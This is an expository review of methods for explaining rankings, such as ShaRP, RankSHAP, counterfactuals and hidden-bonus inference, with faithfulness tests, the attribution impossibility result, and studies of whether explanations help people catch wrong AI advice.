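For candidate B, ShaRP gives both features a value of zero. Her marks are exactly halfway between A's and C's, so borrowing their marks leaves her average place at 2. The zeros are correct, but they don't explain why A is above her, which is probably what B wants to know.

ShaRP's pairwise option addresses this by using A as the only donor. With both of A's marks, B would tie with A at place 1.5. Replacing only her interview mark with A's would give her a score of 65 and leave her second, while replacing only her test mark would give her 76 and put her first. The test therefore gets −0.75 and the interview +0.25. (The total is half a place, although B is a whole place behind A, because B would only tie with A if she had both of A's marks. Pliatsika and colleagues also report totals of half the difference in rank.) The employer could simply tell B: "A did much better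 on the test, and you did slightly better in the interview."

An explanation of why one item ranks above another depends heavily on which rival is chosen for the comparison. In the computer science ranking, Georgia Tech was 5th, Stanford 6th and the University of Michigan 7th. Georgia Tech was ahead of Stanford only because of systems research, as Stanford had higher values in the other three areas. Michigan was also stronger than Stanford in systems research, but not by enough to make up for the other areas. If Stanford compared itself only with Georgia Tech, it might conclude that its weakness in systems research was decisive, but it ranked above Michigan despite that weakness.

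An explanation like this also reveals information about the rival, which matters when the employer has to protect other applicants' data. B could use the numbers to work out A's marks.

### Explaining a whole list

The person responsible for a search engine may want to know what shaped a whole page of results. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2025) divides the quality of the entire list among its features, which are words in the paper's experiments. It measures quality with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is the list's DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order. A list's DCG is the sum of its items' relevance scores, each divided by log₂(position + 1).

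Suppose candidates A, B and C have relevance 3, 2 and 1. The order A, B, C has a DCG of 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76, the highest possible, so its NDCG is 1. The reverse order has an NDCG of 0.79. Giving all three candidates the average interview mark removes the interview's effect and leaves the order unchanged. Removing the test instead reverses the order. Removing both leaves all three tied, and the average NDCG over the six possible orders is 0.895. The Shapley values are then 0.16 for the test and −0.05 for the interview. These values describe the whole list, and C would need a different calculation to learn about her own place.

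Chowdhury and colleagues want any attribution method for rankings to satisfy four axioms:

- **Rank-efficiency:** the contributions add up to the difference in quality between the list with all the features and the list with every feature at its baseline value.
- **Rank-missingness:** a feature that never changes the quality gets zero.
- **Rank-symmetry:** two features that have the same effect in every combination get equal contributions.
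- **Rank-monotonicity:** if a feature adds at least as much quality in one ranker as in another, whatever the other features, then its contribution in the first ranker is at least as large.

The paper adds two conditions for the measure of quality. The measure must not fall when an item becomes more relevant, or when a more relevant item swaps places with a less relevant one ranked above it. The paper claims that only a sum of relevance terms, each multiplied by a position term, can satisfy both conditions. This seems wrong, since the square of DCG satisfies both and is not such a sum. The Shapley value is still the right way to share out a chosen measure under these axioms, but the axioms don't determine which measure to choose.

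Human relevance judgements are also often unavailable, so the paper allows using the ranker's own scores instead. The ranker's original order then has a perfect NDCG by definition, so the attributions can explain how the ranker arrived at its order but not whether the order was any good.

Chowdhury and colleagues sampled 250 queries from the test sets of MS MARCO, which comes from Bing searches, and Robust04, which consists of news articles. They explained rankings produced by a word-matching formula and by models based on BERT, T5 and Llama 2, which are language models. For each explanation, they kept the seven most important words, rebuilt the order from these alone, and compared it with the original using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if every pair of items is in the same order in both lists and −1 if every pair is reversed.

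For BERT's top ten results on MS MARCO, RankSHAP reached 0.59, RankingSHAP 0.45, Rank-LIME 0.41 and random attributions 0.12. For the top 100, RankSHAP fell to 0.39, so seven words leave much of a long ranking unexplained. The paper reports an average lead of about 26% over the best competitor. RankSHAP's six figures for BERT are identical on the two collections, and so are its six for T5, which is unlikely by chance and may be a copying error.

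Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the attributions made sense to humans in a study with 30 people. Each participant saw ten sets of five short passages, with a bar chart of the words that one of the methods had marked as important. Participants ordered the passages and guessed the original query. The researchers compared the participants' order with BERT's, and a language model rated how close the guesses were to the real query.

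| Attributions shown | Agreement with BERT's order (tau) | Similarity of guessed query (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| EXS, an earlier method | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Participants who saw random attributions still did better than chance, probably because they could read the passages. The paper reports that RankSHAP beat the strongest baseline by 19.1% on ordering, but that figure matches its lead over Rank-LIME. The strongest baseline in the table is RankingSHAP, which RankSHAP beat by about 8%. On guessing queries, the paper reports a lead of at least 30.9%, but the table shows 19%. The results still favour RankSHAP, but its advantage on ordering is small for a study of this size.

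RankingSHAP, from Heuss and colleagues, applies the same replacement values to every item, ranks the altered list and measures its similarity to the original order. The standard measure is Kendall's tau, but users can choose another, such as one based only on the top k or on a single document's position. In the three-candidate example, tau is 1 with the test alone, −1 with the interview alone and 0 when everybody ties, so the test gets 1.5 and the interview −0.5. The RankSHAP values have the same ratio, but the ratios could differ for longer lists because NDCG gives more weight to the top and tau weights all pairs equally.

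Heuss and colleagues claim that RankingSHAP satisfies the Shapley axioms, since it applies the ordinary Shapley formula to a single number, but Chowdhury and colleagues claim that it fails all four. The example supports Heuss and colleagues on efficiency, because 1.5 and −0.5 add up to 1, the change in tau from no features to both. The criticism seems to rest on a different formula, which compares the ranker's order with that of an approximate model. A fairer objection would be that tau gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top.

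The fictional hiring model multiplies the scores of graduates from one university by 0.7. In one group of four, this penalty moves a graduate of that university from first to third, despite having the best record. RankingSHAP, which explains the whole list, gave "university" a higher value for this group than for an ordinary one, while SHAP on the individual scores did not. An auditor who compared the two groups using RankingSHAP would have a reason to look into the university feature. A high value alone would not prove bias, however, because in another group the feature mattered due to differences in the universities' grading scales.

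### Imitating the ranker with a simpler one

LIME explains a score by altering the input many times, recording the model's outputs and fitting a weighted sum that approximates the model for similar inputs. The weights are the explanation. EXS, an early adaptation to search, does this for each document separately, testing whether the altered document would still make the top k, and then adds up the results.

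Rank-LIME (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2023) fits the weighted sum to whole lists, looking for weights that put the items in nearly the same order as the opaque ranker does. The order changes in jumps as the weights change gradually, which makes the weights hard to fit, so Rank-LIME measures error with a smooth approximation of NDCG.

In the RankSHAP paper, Chowdhury and colleagues write that EXS and Rank-LIME each give contradictory attributions under different settings. Two of these researchers had helped develop Rank-LIME, which makes the criticism more convincing. Heuss and colleagues left Rank-LIME out of their hiring example because it can't easily handle categorical data such as university names.

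For text search, one can also imitate an opaque ranker with a simple ranker that counts matching words, adding words to the query until the two orders are similar. Suppose a search for "jaguar speed" returns ten documents, which form 45 pairs. The simple ranker puts 25 of these pairs in the same order as the opaque one, and adding "animal" and "prey" to the query raises this to 40. The added words suggest that the opaque ranker favoured pages about the cat rather than the car.

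A single simple ranker may imitate a model poorly when relevance depends on several factors, so Lyu and Anand combine several simple rankers in *Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers*. In the jaguar example, the last five pairs might depend on how close together the words appear, which a second simple ranker could measure. Adding rankers makes the explanation longer, and a reader has to understand how each one works.

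A model that imitates a ranker well may still reach the same order for different reasons. Explanation methods designed for rankings are not always more faithful than general ones. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström (2024) found in *Local Point-wise Explanations of LambdaMART* that which method was most faithful depended on how faithfulness was measured.

### What would have to change

Candidate C may care more about how to come second than about why she came third. The test and interview have equal weights, so 19 more marks on either would take her past B. She could easily misread her ShaRP values, −1.25 for the test and +0.25 for the interview, as advice to work only on the test. Attributions describe the effect of her current marks compared with other people's, not the effect of an extra mark, which depends on the weights.

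A counterfactual explanation states the change C needed: "With a test mark of 69 instead of 50, you would have come second." If the formula is published, finding this change takes one line of arithmetic. If the ranker is opaque, somebody has to run it repeatedly on altered versions of C's application and look for the smallest change that works. The search should exclude changes that C can't make, such as becoming younger.

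Another method is to keep C's marks fixed and change the weights. C would overtake B only if the test counted for less than about 9% of the score, and at that point she would overtake A as well. It would therefore be pointless for her to contest the result by arguing for a 40% weight instead of 50%.

The Court of Justice accepted that a counterfactual can be enough to explain a credit profile, but a rank is harder to explain this way because rivals may change too. If B retakes the test and gets 80, C would need 79 to come second. If all three candidates gain 19 marks on the test, their order stays the same. So if an employer tells every candidate how to gain a place, the advice cannot work for all of them.

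The employer should at least say that the counterfactual assumes the same rivals with the same marks. A range based on past rounds could be more useful. If the score needed to beat the second-placed candidate had varied between 66 and 71, the employer could tell C that, with the same interview mark, a test mark of 69 would have been enough in the easiest round and 79 in the hardest.

### Inferring hidden bonuses from a ranking

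All the methods so far require running the ranker or at least knowing its formula, which an outsider usually can't do. In *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses*, Yan, Shetiya and colleagues (2026) start from a finished ranking and everyone's marks. They assume that each person's score is a weighted sum of those marks, plus a bonus for members of certain groups. Their method infers the weights, the size of each bonus and who received it, without any data on group membership.

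Their example has eight university applicants:

| Applicant | Test | SAT | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c2 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 1 |
| c3 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 2 |
| c1 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 3 |
| c5 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| c6 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5 |
| c7 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 6 |
| c4 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 7 |
| c8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8 |

Applicant c4 has better marks than c5 on both exams but ranks three places lower. No weighted sum can produce this if higher marks never count against anyone, so under the method's assumptions c5 must have received a bonus. So must c6, who ranks above c7 with lower marks on both exams. The actual formula was 2 × test + SAT, plus 5 points for the underprivileged applicants, c5, c6 and c8.

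The ranking does not fully determine these values. With the same weights and the same three recipients, any bonus between 3.7 and 5.5 would give the same order. The ranking also gives no evidence that c8 received a bonus, because c8 would come last even without one. An auditor could therefore prove that some applicants got extra points under this model, but not how many points or who else got them.

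For larger rankings, Yan and colleagues turn the problem into a set of inequalities. Each person's total must be higher than that of the person ranked below, and the number of people with a bonus must stay within a limit the user sets. Standard optimisation software then looks for weights, bonuses and group members that satisfy all the inequalities. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every large case quickly, but many practical cases are manageable.

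The researchers tested the method on the marks of about 385,000 candidates in a 2009 entrance exam in India. They first added 4 points for women in one experiment and a further group bonus in another. With one group, the software explained a ranking of 300,000 people within 30 minutes. The paper reports that the method recovered the bonuses and their recipients exactly, presumably because far fewer other answers fit such a long ranking than fit a list of eight. But the researchers had added these bonuses themselves and made the ranking with the kind of formula the method assumes.

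In a real ranking, an employer might also count references that the auditor can't see, and an auditor using the method could then mistake a good reference for a bonus. Yan and colleagues suggest that finding no solution would be evidence of unequal bonuses within a group. It could equally mean that the ranker doesn't use a weighted sum, so an auditor would have to rule that out first.

### What each method needs

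| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShaRP, rank or top k | Which features put this item where it is? | Everyone's features, and the ability to run the ranker on altered items | Doubles with each feature; exact results took 0.02 seconds for one of 189 departments and 33 minutes for one of 3,546 people |
| ShaRP, pairwise | Why is A above B? | As above | About 2.5 seconds for a pair among the same 3,546 people |
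| RankSHAP | Which features account for the quality of the whole list? | The ability to run the ranker on altered lists, and relevance scores or estimates | Up to 5,000 altered inputs per explanation in its experiments |
| RankingSHAP | Which features account for the order of the whole list? | The ability to run the ranker on altered lists, and background data | High with many features, so it relies on sampling |
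| Rank-LIME | Which weighted sum best imitates the ranker on similar lists? | The ability to run the ranker on altered lists | Up to 5,000 altered inputs in the RankSHAP experiments |
| Simple rankers | Which words or simple rules reproduce the order? | The query, the documents and the ranker's order | A search through combinations of words, which grows with each added ranker |
| Counterfactuals | What change would move this item to a given place? | The formula or the ability to run the ranker, and the rivals' scores | Almost nothing for a published formula; many runs for an opaque ranker |
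| Hidden group bonuses | Which weights and bonuses could have produced this order? | Everyone's marks and the full ranking, but not the ranker | Under 30 minutes for 300,000 people with three marks; with 50,000 people, it timed out beyond 11 features |

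## Computational tests of whether explanations match the ranker

Two of these methods can give different explanations of the same ranking, so researchers need to check whether either one matches what the ranker did. They can do much of this by computer, without showing the explanations to anyone. They change the features an explanation names and see how the output responds, or they build a ranker whose workings they know and see whether the method finds them.

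### Removing features, or keeping only those

Suppose an opaque ranker gives a job applicant a score of 20, based on her experience, test mark, interview and references. An auditor can blank out some of these, for example by setting them to zero, and run the ranker again:

| What the ranker receives | Score |
| --- | --- |
| All four features | 20 |
| All except experience | 8 |
| All except the test | 17 |
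| All except the interview | 18 |
| All except references | 19 |
| Experience and test only | 1 |
| Test and interview only | 7 |
| Interview and references only | 6 |
| Experience and references only | 5 |

The scores come from an example with four unnamed features in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026).

An explanation names the test and the interview as the two most important features. One way to check it is to remove them and see how far the score falls:

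comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Here x is the application, s is the score and R is the set of named features. Without the test and interview, the score falls from 20 to 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. A high number means the score depended on the named features.

The auditor can also keep the named features and remove everything else:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

This gives 20 − 7 = 13, which is a poor result. Despite the name, a low number is better, because it means the named features were nearly enough to produce the score.

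If the explanation gives each feature a number, the auditor can use those numbers to predict what each removal will do. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Suppose an explanation assigns 2 to experience, 4 to the test, 3 to the interview and 1 to references. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The errors are −10, 1, 1 and 0, so infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 25.5. Nearly all of this comes from the value for experience, which is much too low.

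Removing features from an application tests their effect on its score, which can change without changing anyone's place. To test an explanation of a placement, the auditor should rank the whole list again after each removal. Blanking out features can also create applications unlike any the ranker has seen, such as one with excellent references and a test mark of zero, and the ranker's output for such applications may be erratic.

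None of these measures tests whether the ranking is good. If a ranker sorted applicants by postcode, an explanation that named the postcode would pass easily. Users would then have reason to believe that the ranker sorts by postcode, and therefore reason to stop using it.

### When the measures give opposite results

The same applicant could receive three different explanations:

| Attributions (experience, test, interview, references) | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
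| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Experience, test | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Test, interview | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Interview, references | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes first on one measure, and the one with a perfect infidelity score comes last on the other two. This happens because the features work in combination. Removing experience does more damage than removing any other single feature, but experience and the test contribute almost nothing without the other two. Shanklin and colleagues built the example to prove that such reversals are possible, so it doesn't show how common they are.

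They argue that calling an explanation "faithful" does not determine which measure is right, because an explanation can mean several things. "These features mattered most" could mean that they were necessary for the score, that they were enough to produce it, or that changing one of them would have changed the score by a given amount. People have to decide which of these claims they need.

Their case study is the notice that US lenders send to people they refuse. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons in these notices by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's predicted risk, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to the credit history and the credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists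 the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Measuring one change at a time can also miss problems that matter. If the 4 points applied when either problem was present, fixing only one would leave the score unchanged, and the lender would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

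For a rejected applicant who wants to correct an error or try again, it seems most useful for an explanation to get the effect of single changes right. An auditor who wants to know whether a ranking depends on race should instead remove race and anything that could stand in for it, then check whether the order changes. Whoever runs the test should choose the measure before seeing the results, because an employer could otherwise pick one that its explanation passes.

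### Testing against a ranker with known contributions

If researchers know how much each feature really contributed, they can compare an explanation with the truth directly. An additive ranker makes this possible, because it gives each feature a separate sub-score and adds them up:

f(d) = f₁(d₁) + f₂(d₂) + … + fₘ(dₘ)

Here d is a document and d₁ to dₘ are its features. A small neural network can produce each sub-score, so a feature's effect can follow almost any curve, but no feature alters the effect of another.

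A simple way to compare the explanation with the truth is to count how many of the top k features they share:

overlap(k) = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Suppose the true sub-scores are 6 for the test, 3 for the interview, 1 for references and 0 for experience. If an explanation ranks these features in the order test, references, experience, interview, its overlap with the true ranking is 1 for the top feature, 1/2 for the top two and 2/3 for the top three.

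Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues, in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, trained an additive ranker on Yahoo search data with 100 features per document. They took 20 queries and explained the documents ranked 2nd and 10th for each. They tested four new variants of LIME, which differ in how they generate altered copies of a document, against standard LIME, SHAP, two earlier adaptations for search (LIRME and EXS) and random numbers. They used two measures: rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list, and the total overlap across all values of k. These are some of the results with 5,000 altered copies:

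| Method | Rank-biased overlap, 2nd place | Total overlap, 2nd place | Rank-biased overlap, 10th place | Total overlap, 10th place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New variant, evenly spread copies | 0.21 | 2.46 | 0.23 | 2.31 |
| New variant, random noise | 0.20 | 2.44 | 0.19 | 2.31 |
| New variant, blends of similar documents | 0.19 | 2.12 | 0.19 | 2.13 |
| EXS, score version | 0.22 | 1.99 | 0.22 | 1.96 |
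| LIRME | 0.20 | 1.98 | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| SHAP | 0.20 | 1.96 | 0.21 | 1.98 |
| Random numbers | 0.19 | 1.93 | 0.20 | 1.93 |

The paper concludes that the new variants are the most faithful in most cases. On total overlap, the best of them did beat random numbers by 27% for documents in 2nd place. On rank-biased overlap, which depends most on the top few features, hardly any method did better than chance. Those are the features an applicant would see in a short explanation. (The scale of the total is also unclear. With 100 features, a random order should get about 50, or 0.5 as an average, so only the comparison with the random row means much.)

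Standard LIME and SHAP did about as well as random numbers on both measures. Part of the reason may be that the researchers compared SHAP with the wrong ground truth. Suppose one feature adds 5 points to every document's score. Its sub-score is 5, but SHAP measures contributions relative to an average document and would give it zero. Zero is the better explanation of the order, since a bonus that every document gets doesn't change the ranking. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues do not mention subtracting the average from the sub-scores before comparing them.

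Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the choice of reference as one of five hidden choices behind such methods. The others are what it means for a feature to be absent, the path from the reference to the actual input, which altered inputs count as similar, and what quantity to pass back through a neural network. They cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, which compared how pairs of methods ordered the features for the same prediction. The median correlation was below 0.5, where identical orders would give 1. Some of that disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, so two explanations can differ without either being wrong.

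### Two interchangeable features

An explanation can also change when the operator retrains the model. Suppose an employer gives every applicant two tests of the same skill, A and B, and the marks nearly always agree. A ranker can rely mainly on A or mainly on B and predict equally well. Which one it relies on may depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training.

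Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, prove that in this situation no ordering of features by importance can be all of the following:

- faithful: if a model gives A a larger attribution than B, the ordering puts A above B
- stable: the ordering is the same for every model that the training could have produced
- complete: for every two features, one is above the other

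Suppose an ordering is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it must put one test above the other, say A above B. Because it is stable, it must do this for every model. But training could have produced a model that relies more on B, and to be faithful to that model, the ordering must put B above A. It can't do both, so no ordering can have all three properties. The same argument works if it starts with B above A.

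If training is equally likely to favour either of two features, two separately trained models will disagree about their order half the time (½ × ½ + ½ × ½). Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with different seeds on a dataset of breast tumour measurements. Two measurements of size, whose correlation was 0.98, switched order of importance in 48% of comparisons. Correlation alone was not enough to cause this. Two other measurements had a correlation of 0.82, but one clearly mattered more and their order flipped only 2% of the time. Changes in the test data also added to the overall instability. When the researchers kept the test data fixed, the share of feature pairs that flipped more than 10% of the time fell from 37% to 23%.

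One solution is to allow ties and report that A and B matter equally. Another is to average the attributions over many trained models, but for the two size measurements, the order still flipped 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. The paper reports no flips with averages of 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so each average probably contained the same ones. Its formula suggests that about 120 are needed to reduce flips to 5%.

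The theorem is less alarming than its title because it shows only that no single ordering can describe models that work differently, which is unsurprising. An employer can still explain last week's ranking by describing the model that produced it. But the main reason the employer gives may be an accident of training. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining the model could change which of the two appears in a refusal notice as the principal reason.

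The theorem is also about the order of features, not applicants. The applicants' order may stay the same when the explanation changes. Suppose one trained model calculates 0.9A + 0.1B from an applicant's scores on tests A and B, and another calculates 0.1A + 0.9B. An applicant with 70 on both tests scores 70 either way, and only her "most important feature" changes. An applicant with 80 on A and 60 on B scores 78 from the first model and 62 from the second, so her place in the ranking could depend on the random seed used in training.

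The employer should name the two tests together in the first applicant's explanation, without claiming that one mattered more. Caraker and colleagues similarly recommend giving the total contribution of the correlated group and warning that the order within it is unreliable. The second applicant needs more than a better explanation, and she has good grounds to ask the employer to retrain the model several times and check how often she would have made the shortlist.

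### Reasons from a language model

A language model can rank items and explain its rankings in fluent English, so its explanations are easy to believe. In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations at Walmart. They gave two now-old models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28 facts about a shopper and a grocery item, such as how often the shopper had bought it. Each model had to score the chance that the shopper would buy the item in the next order, name the three facts that were its strongest evidence, and write a short explanation.

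The researchers then took two other rankers, a tree-based model (XGBoost) and a neural network, and replaced the three named features with their median values. If the named features carried useful information, the quality of the ranking should fall. They measured quality by comparing the ranking with what shoppers went on to buy, using 100 shoppers from each of three datasets. The table gives the fall in NDCG for the top five items when they masked features in the tree-based ranker:

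| Source of the three features | Instacart | Dunnhumby | In-house data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| SHAP on the same ranker | 0.039 | 0.084 | 0.126 |
| Attributions from the neural network | 0.036 | 0.112 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.012 | −0.015 | 0.074 |
| GPT-4o | 0.046 | −0.032 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4o, revised prompt | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.102 |

On the Instacart data, the three features GPT-4o named mattered at least as much as those SHAP chose. On the Dunnhumby data, the ranking got slightly better without the features GPT-4o named. The revised prompt, which also told the model how each value compared with others, helped on every measure for the in-house data but on fewer than half for the other two datasets. With 100 shoppers per dataset, the smaller differences may be due to chance. Masking can also understate a feature's importance when a similar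 feature remains. For example, when the researchers mask purchases in the last 90 days, the ranker can still use purchases in the last 60.

The written explanations were much more accurate than the choice of features. In 3,599 explanations for Instacart, 99.6% of the numbers matched the data, and the text rarely mentioned a kind of evidence that the model had not cited. A shopper who checked the explanation "you bought this in four of your last six orders" would usually find it true, but would not learn whether those purchases affected the recommendation.

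These results do not show whether the language models described their own reasoning, because the researchers masked the features in other rankers. A more direct test would be to change a fact that a language model cited, ask the same model for a new score, and compare the effect with that of changing a fact it didn't cite.

### Rankers that people can read

Operators could avoid many of these problems by using a ranker whose scoring people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. She argued that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model and could replace it, and that any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. She also argued that opaque models are often no more accurate than good readable ones when the data consists of meaningful features, such as age or number of missed payments.

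Her first argument applies to explanations of a whole model. An explanation of a single placement can be simple and completely true, such as "with one more year of experience, you would have been 39th". But someone has to run the opaque model to find that out, and the applicant has to trust them. With a readable ranker, the applicant could work it out herself.

The simplest kind is a scorecard, which gives points for each answer and adds them up, as lenders have done for decades. An additive ranker is more flexible because it can fit a curve to each feature, and a reader can still look up how much each feature contributed.

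The cost in accuracy depends on the task. Cao and colleagues included a very simple readable ranker in their comparison, which sorts items by the share of the shopper's past orders that contained them. These are the NDCG scores for the top five items:

| Ranker | Instacart | Dunnhumby | In-house data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of past orders | 0.630 | 0.627 | 0.674 |
| XGBoost | 0.696 | 0.653 | 0.716 |
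| Neural network | 0.678 | 0.666 | 0.730 |
| GPT-4o | 0.657 | 0.566 | 0.624 |

The simple rule scored 6–10% lower than the best trained model, but higher than GPT-4o on two of the three datasets. It uses only one of the 28 features. A scorecard that uses several might well close some of the gap, but the researchers did not test one. A loss of this size could matter a great deal for urgent scans, though it hardly matters for grocery suggestions.

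It is less clear how additive rankers compare with the best opaque ones. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues write that the original study of neural additive rankers found them better than other neural rankers on tabular data. *Explanations for black-box rankers with Generalized Additive Models* (Wang, 2024) reports only that they beat older additive models. This narrower claim is safer to rely on. Wang also warns that additive rankers can be too slow for real-time ranking, and that with many features they may fit the training data too closely and do badly on new cases.

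A purely additive ranker also can't represent combinations, such as a short credit history that matters only alongside heavy use of credit. Its developer can add a term for a known combination, but each extra term makes the ranker harder to read.

Readable rankers are hardest to build for images and free text, where the inputs are pixels or words. The DWP's message-flagging tool shows that a ranker can add up weights for words, but this kind of ranker works poorly when meaning depends on context. For example, "I am not homeless any more" contains the word "homeless". For a scan, somebody would first have to turn the image into features that a person could name, which may be the difficult part.

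Even a formula that anyone can read may contain an arbitrary choice. Developers often use a method called Lasso to get a short formula, and Caraker and colleagues point out that it keeps one feature from a correlated group and gives the others a weight of zero. An employer who used it might count test A this year and test B next year. An applicant who scored 80 on one and 60 on the other would still have her ranking depend on which test was counted, but she could see that choice in the formula and object.

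## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation can describe a ranker accurately and still do little to help a caseworker notice when the ranker has put an urgent file too low. Researchers study this by giving participants advice that is sometimes wrong, showing some participants an explanation as well, and recording how often participants follow the advice.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

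Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose software labels 100 case files as urgent or not urgent and gets 80 right. The caseworker can accept or reverse each label:

| | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Files classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 72 | 14 | 10% | 70% | 78 |
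| With explanations | 48 | 8 | 40% | 40% | 60 |

These explanations make the caseworker more sceptical of every label, but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. She accepts right labels 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones in both rows, and 18 more files end up in the wrong class with the explanations. A study that reported only over-reliance would make the explanations look like a success.

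Testing only correct advice has the opposite problem, because an explanation that persuaded people to accept everything would do very well. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice to keep the study short, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

Researchers also differ in which cases they count. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) count only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's, because people who already agree with the AI almost always keep their answer. Other researchers count every case, so rates from different experiments are not directly comparable.

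Even specialists can rely far too heavily on a model's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A run of good results at the top of a ranking could mislead a caseworker in the same way.

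### Reasons for the output

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how a University of Michigan team tested whether explanations would help clinicians spot a biased model. The team asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model the team had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

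About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. When the model was biased, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so it did contain a clue that something was wrong. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows how it changed, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
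| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but the clinician has to work out that bone density is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia. A sentence such as "the model predicted pneumonia mainly because the patient is 83" might be easier to reject, though the team did not test one.

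Other experiments in medicine have had mixed results:

- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice raised dermatologists' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not significantly raise it further, although, as the title indicates, the dermatologists became more trusting and confident.
- *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a small benefit. Among 76 dermatologists, average accuracy was 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. Explanations went with better results for 34 of them and worse results for 20.
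- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a test with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap. The last increase was not significant.

Written reasoning looks more promising in one experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and a scan. Some had no help, and the others had advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. Those who saw a plain answer were 5.0 points more accurate than those without help, but this difference was not statistically significant.

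Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their other results make this doubtful. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a plain answer, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4's answers were right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, although they point out that this also removed the cases where the advice made the most difference. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also repeated the model's wrong diagnosis about as often (30%) as those who saw a plain answer (25–31%).

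### Evidence to check, and reasons for uncertainty

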